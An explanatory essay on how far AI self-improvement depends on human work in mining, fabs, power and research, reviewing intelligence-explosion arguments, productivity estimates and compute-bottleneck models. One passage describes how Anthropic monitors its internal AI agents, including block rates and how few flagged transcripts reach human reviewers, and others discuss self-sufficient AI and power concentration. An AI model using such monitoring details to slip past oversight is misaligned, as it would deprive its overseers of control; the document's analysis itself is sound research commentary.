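# How far AI self-improvement depends on human labour in chip production, power supply and engineering

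## What is AI self-improvement, and where do people enter it?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make better AI systems. It becomes recursive when the improved systems take over that work and do it better still. Each new system needs chips and electricity, and people still mine the raw materials, build the factories and run the power stations. How far AI can speed up its own development therefore depends partly on how much of this work people must keep doing, and how fast they can do it. Since the 1960s, researchers have mostly focused on a different question, which is how intelligent a machine must be before it can design its own successor.

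### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

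The definition covers only intellectual work. A machine that met it could design a better chip but would still need people to build the factory and supply the power. In his famous passage, Good goes straight from designing better machines to the intelligence explosion without mentioning how the machines would be built or powered.

In Good's defence, an ultraintelligent machine could design robots to do the building, though existing factories and human workers would have to make the first of those robots, which takes time. A stronger defence is that a "better machine" may simply be the old hardware running a better program, in which case nobody has to build new hardware.

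*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In its models, progress can slow even after AI fully automates its own research, either because new ideas get harder to find or because the process runs short of something AI cannot supply.

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. In the loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every tool people have made. A much stricter sense requires a technology to have taken over the whole process of improving itself. Other writers focus mainly on acceleration, whether or not people still do part of the work. The core idea is that AI systems do the work of improving the next AI systems, which then do that work better. This leaves open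 how much people contribute.

"Intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. It usually means rapid and accelerating AI progress driven by AI's own work, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They test for a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. They also distinguish what AI could do from what it is doing. AI might match human researchers at equal cost while people kept the jobs for years because of regulation or slow adoption.

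### Three feedback loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide AI self-improvement by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, while the chips stay the same. In the chip technology loop, AI researches and designs better chips, so the same factories (fabs) produce more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes building and running the fabs.

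| Loop | Work AI would have to take over | Main delay in going round once |
|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI developers | Training a new model: about three months |
| Chip technology | All research and design at semiconductor firms | Bringing new technology into fabs and making a stock of chips: many months |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running fabs, including mining and transport | Building new fabs: years |

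These are rough figures for 2025, and the authors expect AI to shorten them. Each loop has faster and slower parts. Fine-tuning a finished model takes much less than three months. The American chip designer NVIDIA can often send a new design into production immediately. An advance at ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, takes effect only after somebody has built the new machine and installed it in a fab.

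Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go round a loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. A loop that has to wait for new buildings cannot meet that condition unless construction times fall that rapidly too, though it could still be very fast by ordinary standards.

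Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over the loops in the order shown in the table. Software comes first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data they need. The short delay also gives them a reason to start there. Chip research is harder to automate because much of it relies on tacit knowledge, which specialists pass on through practice and have not written down, and those specialists work for other companies. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea takes a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it needs robots that can do a very wide range of manual jobs, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI.

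The order is plausible, but the second and third loops are harder to separate than they appear. Chip research is classed as virtual because the classification covers only its cognitive part. If an experiment needs a technician to load silicon discs and service a tool, the chip technology loop still contains human labour even after AI does all the thinking.

Even if the software loop is weak, the loops add to one another, and the slower two could still produce an explosion later. Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate on its own once AI had taken it over completely. Its estimates are 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, the loop that depends most on human labour today.

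### From quartz mine to trained model

Chips begin as quartz. Miners dig it out, and furnace workers heat it with carbon to extract raw silicon. Chemical plant operators purify the silicon. Other workers grow it into large crystals and saw them into thin discs called wafers. Drivers, dockers and ships' crews move the material between these sites, often across borders.

The wafers go to a fab, which may belong to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Before the first wafer arrives, construction crews put up the building, electricians and pipefitters connect it, and equipment makers such as ASML supply the machines. These equipment makers have suppliers who need specialised machinery of their own, so the supply chain goes back many steps. Once the fab is running, technicians maintain the tools and process engineers trace the causes of faulty chips. Chip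 designers, often on another continent, draw up the circuits that the fab prints. Other workers join the processors to memory chips and mount them in servers.

Another set of construction workers and electricians then builds a data centre, where technicians replace failed parts. Power plant operators and line crews keep it supplied with electricity. Most discussions of self-improvement begin with the AI researchers, but they come in only at this stage. To produce a trained model, they write the training code, choose the data and decide which experiments get chips.

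AI depends on some of these people to keep running and on others to grow. The software loop would soon halt if power plant operators stopped work, but it could continue on existing chips if fab builders did. Only self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and infrastructure that could keep running and multiplying if there were no people, would need neither kind of work.

### Compute, bottlenecks and substitutes

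*Compute* is the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running AI. It depends on the number and quality of the chips and on the power to run them, much as a bakery's output depends on its ovens and gas supply.

*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A baker who learns to bake each loaf in half the time has in effect doubled the number of ovens. Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency gains in AI by the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, a fixed stock of chips could do in 2026 what would have taken 700 times as many chips in 2019. GPT-2 is an old and modest target, however, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also cover what models can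 do in practice and how the gains vary with scale.

*Diminishing returns* means that each improvement tends to take more research than the last. The baker's first week of tinkering might save ten minutes a loaf, and the following month only one. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress takes more and more research. Good's conclusion therefore does not follow automatically, partly because a machine twice as capable may face a problem more than twice as hard.

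A *bottleneck* is an input so hard to replace that a shortage of it limits output, however plentiful the other inputs are. Ten extra bakers add little bread if there is only one oven. In AI research, human judgement could become a bottleneck if AI agents learn to do most parts of the job but not all of them. The compute used in experiments could also become a bottleneck.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. It is high for margarine and butter, which are nearly interchangeable in many recipes, and close to zero for flour and an oven. Suppose research labour and compute start with equal weight in the standard textbook formula, and labour then increases 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can take it past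 double. How much a vast workforce of AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips therefore depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below one.

Plain *elasticity*, by contrast, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues build their models from these elasticities and ask how much better the next generation of AI becomes when the present one improves a little. In their baseline model, research labour is the only human input. The work of miners, fab technicians and electricians is included only indirectly, as part of the supply of compute, which the model holds fixed.

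### Could one project improve itself alone?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how much of the world an improving AI would need. Their long series of blog posts fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later distinguished a "local" foom, inside a single project, from a "global" one across the whole economy. He thought the local kind was likely, but Hanson disagreed. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book that describes the local scenario as one AI system and a small team that start with resources "tiny on a global scale" and find a big innovation in software architecture.

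Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to make further improvements, and keeps the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson could find was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s, and it broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them.

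*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) had already argued that the worldwide division of labour made people rich, and that futurists keep imagining parts of the economy that can do without it. The 2008 posts add that when firms in a race between AI projects need inputs from one another, suppliers share in the winner's gains, which makes it harder for one firm to pull far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he proposed testing a loop's strength by changing its input and seeing how much its output changes. Intel's engineers already used computers to design computers, but Yudkowsky guessed that with ten-year-old machines, their next doubling of chip performance might have taken 19 months instead of 18. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they made, each doubling in speed would halve the wait for the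 next. The waits would be 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and the endless series would add up to three years.

Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration and said that nothing like it would happen. The guess about Intel was an outsider's, and one commenter objected that engineers could not simulate modern chips on 1998 hardware. Hanson made the more fundamental objection that each factor in a loop can encourage the next without growth speeding up. The models of Cunningham and colleagues imply the same when the links are weak.

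The part of Yudkowsky's thought experiment most relevant to human labour is its assumption that the simulated engineers had robotic hands and sensors fast enough to keep up with them, and that the rest of the economy, including customers and investors, ran on the same chips. Yudkowsky wrote that if hands and sensors were the limit, their rate of improvement would have to go into the equation instead. If AI thinks ever faster but people still build fabs at human speed, the waits for faster chips stop shrinking once physical work accounts for most of them.

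Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Debate, Again*, arguing that the economics of growth is the best guide available. Many new factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth has made only three sudden, lasting jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were spread more widely each time. Hanson called the evidence from these three cases "useful if weak".

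Separating the three loops makes the old disagreement easier to handle, because the answer may differ for each. An explosion in software alone comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture, and Forethought thinks it could concentrate power in one country or even one company. That company would still begin with a huge stock of chips built by a worldwide industry, not with tiny resources. If progress also required better chips, it would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it required many more chips, it would depend on miners, builders and power companies in many countries. A single project could escape that dependence only if it had machines to do their jobs.

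## How much human research and engineering does AI development still need?

AI has taken over more of the human work in the software loop than in the two loops that involve chips. The most detailed figures come from Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They divided the work of making a model into 378 kinds of task, such as designing an experiment or repairing a failed training run, and rated each month how much of it Claude did. According to Globaia, which charts their results, Claude only assisted with most of the work in August 2025. A year later it led or collaborated on more than 90%. It led 26%, up from 1% in March 2026, and no part of the work ran without people. Leading meant that Claude took a broad request, did most of the task and handed the result to a person for approval.

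Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings, then checked them against its staff's judgement. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude's ratings and the staff's matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task matched exactly less often, 35% of the time, so the scale is imprecise whoever applies it. Anthropic has published the totals but not the list of tasks, so outsiders can't tell which jobs people still do.

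The research group Epoch AI has listed 62 tasks that researchers and engineers do at leading developers, and rated AI's role in them. By its ratings, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, allocate compute and decide which models to release, and AI only helps them think. Epoch AI offers these ratings as best guesses to start a discussion.

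People also supervise AI agents, but they review only a small share of the agents' work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. A live monitor blocks roughly one action in 47,000, and people review every blocked action within a week. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for signs of harms that develop more slowly. Other software sorts these transcripts, and about 50 reach a human reviewer.

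The hours people work are a poor measure of how much AI development depends on them. Choosing a research direction may take a small part of the week, but the work that follows can't start until that choice is made.

### Estimates of the speed-up

Estimates of how much faster AI makes this work run from 1.4 times to 12 times, largely because they measure different things.

The low-end estimate comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In early 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI tools, and their answers suggested a productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about speed and value separately because people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have done, such as making unnecessary charts. The survey's weakness is that respondents had to judge their own gains, which people do badly. In a trial that METR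 ran in 2025, experienced programmers got less done with AI tools than without them.

Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026, the company asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real gain is a bit lower, The Decoder reports. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its counting of missing answers as "no". By October, staff who used the newest internal model put their gain at around 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These figures came from informal polls on the company's chat system. METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered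 with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside essay published shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, gave a much lower estimate of about 1.6 times for the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The figure excludes abandoned drafts. But AI may use more lines to do the same job, and Anthropic found Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025. The company calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the rise implies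 for a researcher's whole output, of which code is only a part. If each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, output more than doubles in every standard economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about quality.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference, which means running models to write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but Cunningham and colleagues could find no figures for the share itself. It might have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. The growth figure also measures only the compute that goes into coding, not the results. It is still informative, because researchers can't use the chips that run coding agents for experiments, and OpenAI evidently thinks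 the trade worthwhile.

These measures reveal little about judgement, the part of the job that people have kept. Anthropic tested it more directly by comparing its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Research judgement may therefore not remain exclusive to people. However, the model did not beat the researchers the other 36% of the time, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

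METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and it had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, according to Globaia. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In developers' own tests, models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, Cunningham and colleagues note, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Benchmark questions also differ from the problems that come up in training a real model.

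### The pace at one company

A developer could have very productive staff and still progress slowly if experiments take weeks or good ideas run short. METR therefore tried to measure the pace of progress itself. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

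The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, they have gained about 29. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

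That guess is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The benchmark trend is also unclear, because it falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR adds other companies' models. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and caught up, or the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests.

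I would put more weight on METR's figure than on any of the others, because it concerns the result.

It also fits what the staff said in interviews, that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. It can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Even if a company's engineers each get four times as much done, the company will not progress four times as fast if they still have to queue for the same compute.

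### Does the loop sustain itself?

The pace of progress may double once and then stay constant. Acceleration sustains itself only if each gain leads to a further gain at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this condition to three numbers, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of those numbers exceeds one.

| Link in the loop | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
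| Return to research: growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort | 1 | Both roughly tripled each year |
| Research response: rise in research productivity for each extra point of AI capability | About 9%, very roughly | A fourfold gain reported by staff, spread over 16 points |
| Capability response: points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold | 6.5 | Past models' scores compared with their training compute |

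The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

With a return to research of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the research response has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point of capability must make research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% a point, compounded, which gives a research response of about 0.087. The product of the three numbers is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Each gain therefore leads to another about half as large, and progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

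The research response is by far the weakest input, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it. The fourfold gain is the staff estimate for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It is very probably too high and covers only the human part of research, so the true average could be well below 9%. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

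The October polls allow a rough test for such a rise. Staff said their productivity had doubled within a few months, and a doubling would meet the threshold if capability had risen by no more than about 4.5 points in that time. Anthropic's models gain 29 points a year, so they gain 4.5 points in under two months. Even by these generous self-reports, the loop therefore falls somewhat short of sustaining itself, assuming that a point means about the same on Anthropic's version of the index.

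The return to research is also uncertain. The calibration assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a newer estimate, which covers every stage of building a model, is tenfold. Using the newer estimate raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would pass. But OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests that research effort has also been growing faster than the calibration assumes, which lowers the return again. "Not yet, but getting closer" is a fair reading of the numbers, though a little new data could overturn it.

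### The tasks only people can do

Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a single quantity. Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI objects to models of this kind because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead treats research as a long list of tasks, some of which AI can do while the rest need people. As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

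Suppose humans still do a tenth of the tasks in AI research, and none of the tasks can be skipped. If the developer moves all its researchers onto that tenth, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people as before. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly and at no cost.

In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on research is L ÷ h^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the number of researchers, h is the human-only share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The example above sets σ to zero. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, which means more of one task can partly make up for less of another. For a human-only share of a tenth, this raises the ceiling from 10 times L to about 370 times L. A ceiling that high would hardly limit research for a while. But it stays fixed unless the share keeps shrinking, and new ideas get harder to find in the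 meantime, so long-run progress depends on how fast the share shrinks.

AI also has to do more work per chip. If it can do more tasks but the stock of chips is fixed, the same amount of AI labour must be spread across more tasks. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. Each time the total amount of research done doubles, the human ceiling must at least double, and so must the amount of work AI does per chip.

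Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Across 96 tasks that METR timed skilled professionals doing, each doubling of the time horizon brings about 60% of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of the growth in time horizons that came from better software. On these figures, doubling research raises the human ceiling about elevenfold, far more than required, but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, which barely meets the requirement. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which is the more robust finding.

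If that is right, human researchers are not the main limit on the software loop. However, Tadepalli's use of task length to decide what AI can do is doubtful. A senior researcher might choose next month's direction in an afternoon, while a coding job that AI already does well would take an engineer days. If the last human tasks are short but require difficult judgements, longer time horizons won't remove them as fast as Tadepalli assumes. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that AI may take over these tasks anyway, because its judgement is also improving. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. The share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero in the model, so it can't describe a company that has fully automated its research.

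### Forecasts of full automation

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put METR's findings on Anthropic into its forecasting model. Globaia reports that all six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI development. By this they mean an AI that can do all of a company's coding and has research judgement as good as that of its best people. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat the top human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028.

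Their argument starts from METR's two main estimates, that progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the gain. If both are right, AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of the six had given less than a 4% chance of a pace that high. They deserve credit for changing their minds, but the change also shows how much the forecast depends on one evaluator's judgement of one company.

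Norman, Landes and Waterman, writing in *Scheme*, argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the present pace holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. With a loop, the AI Futures Project's model gives four or five. If the jump reflects one bigger training run and the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they would expect superintelligence around 2030. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration counts against that explanation, though a one-time jump could have other causes.

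Other forecasts are a little later. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That trend is based on six monthly figures, and the last tasks on the list may be much harder than the first.

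The 2027 forecast and the 9% estimate conflict less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues averaged over a period in which AI mostly assisted people, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do the work without them. Reaching that point would remove Tadepalli's human ceiling, but diminishing returns or a shortage of chips for experiments could still keep the acceleration from sustaining itself.

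## How far can AI improve without more chips?

If AI can improve a long way on the chips it already has, miners, builders and fab workers will have little influence over the software loop once it gets going. Otherwise, how fast they work will limit how fast AI improves. Economists have modelled what happens if the stock of chips stays fixed while AI does more and more research, and what happens if compute keeps growing, but more slowly than before.

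### More researchers on the same chips

The main reason to doubt that AI can improve much without more chips is that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers can't tell whether a new training method works without testing it, which takes compute. Careful planning saves some of that compute, but once every experiment is well planned, extra researchers add little. New ideas also keep getting harder to find.

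Economists describe the trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below one, and a fixed amount of compute limits how fast software can progress.

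Suppose ρ is −0.2, the two weights are equal, and K, L and Y all start at 1. If labour rises to 10 and K stays at 1, L^ρ falls to about 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power of 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 2.8, so ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast. A thousand times the labour makes it about 10 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, and progress can't exceed 0.5^−5, or 32, times its starting pace.

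Other values of ρ give very different ceilings. The last three columns show the pace as a multiple of its starting value.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

AI researchers run on chips too. If a company takes half its experimental compute to run them, every ceiling in the table halves.

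Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses this reasoning to argue against an explosion driven by software alone. It borrows an elasticity of 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that at this value the software loop would stall before making AI ten times as efficient, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself. Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* names real-world data as a further bottleneck.

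In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that the manufacturing figure would limit software progress to about six times today's pace, and that progress would slow from there as ideas got harder to find. He puts economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, so the limit could be anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

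### Ways round the ceiling

Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They are hard to establish statistically, and they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. Nobody has tested the formula on a thousandfold change. That is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but it could be wrong in either direction. To show that compute matters less than Epoch AI thinks, Davidson needs reasons specific to AI.

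One is that firms adapt. Estimates of ρ over longer periods come closer to zero, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms gradually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks. However, economies that adapted over decades also built new kinds of machine, whereas here the chips stay the same. Finding a better way to organise research may also take experiments, which use compute. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which enough AI systems could work through a neural network's arithmetic themselves instead of running the network, and accepts that this is impractical. It would use far more compute than the experiment it replaced.

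Another reason is that the economic estimates count workers but ignore their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers imagined a company whose median researchers all became as good as its best one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If talent counts as extra labour, this speedup alone exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 implied by the manufacturing figure, so the guess and the figure can't both be right. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and AI researchers may overrate the importance of choosing experiments well because it is part of their job.

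Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow even if compute doesn't. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so labour and experiments grow together. This would remove the bottleneck if experiments on models of a given ability stayed useful. But better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the number of experiments a company can run on models close to that size stays the same.

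Davidson replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet progress didn't slow. This is a real problem for the sceptics, but the trend is worldwide and may not hold for each leading developer. Private companies have been acquiring a larger share of AI chips, so each of these developers may have been able to run as many large experiments as before.

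AI may also improve in ways that need few large experiments, such as through better tools around a finished model or better training data. Developers need only one such approach to work. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much people can achieve with small experiments. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. AI models did much less well when METR gave six of them up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The volunteers' results are the more useful evidence here, though nobody knows how much of their 33-fold speedup would carry over to the largest models.

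The most important reply is that the ceilings are too low to believe. A ceiling of six means that trillions of superintelligent researchers, set to work today, could not speed up progress more than sixfold. Davidson says they could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early and speed up every layer of the software. A washing machine factory has few comparable savings to make. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and so puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement, formed partly in conversation with AI researchers, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

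Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that AI could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year on existing hardware. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, that is more than ten years of progress in one. With ρ at −0.2, it would take about a thousand times as much labour, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Forethought gives the software loop a 50% chance of meeting a weaker condition, which is that progress accelerates at all.

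According to Infobae, METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back much over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and changed its mind several times during the evaluation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, Mowshowitz notes.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. If it can't, the ratio should hardly change.

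In their baseline model, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. An elasticity this far above one would make labour and compute strong substitutes, so a large AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

An alternative model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must be a certain fraction of the size of the company's largest models. Because those models kept growing, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they can't do without something. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing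 unless the number of experiments rises with them.

The gap between these results matters because, in both models, an elasticity below one nearly rules out a software explosion. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because, in that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

A serious weakness of the −0.10 estimate is that it relies on assumed figures for research compute, which companies seldom publish. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The alternative model therefore uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, which largely accounts for its near-perfect fit and leaves only headcount for relative prices to explain. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate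 "could be badly wrong". The one-third figure may not be right even for OpenAI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of the total.

The baseline result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. The elasticity falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but the baseline is above one and 0.89 is below it, so the data can't settle which side of one the true value is on.

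How far AI can improve without more chips depends on how far the results of small experiments apply to large models. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If researchers can always learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips, but the number is still fixed. To get past that limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

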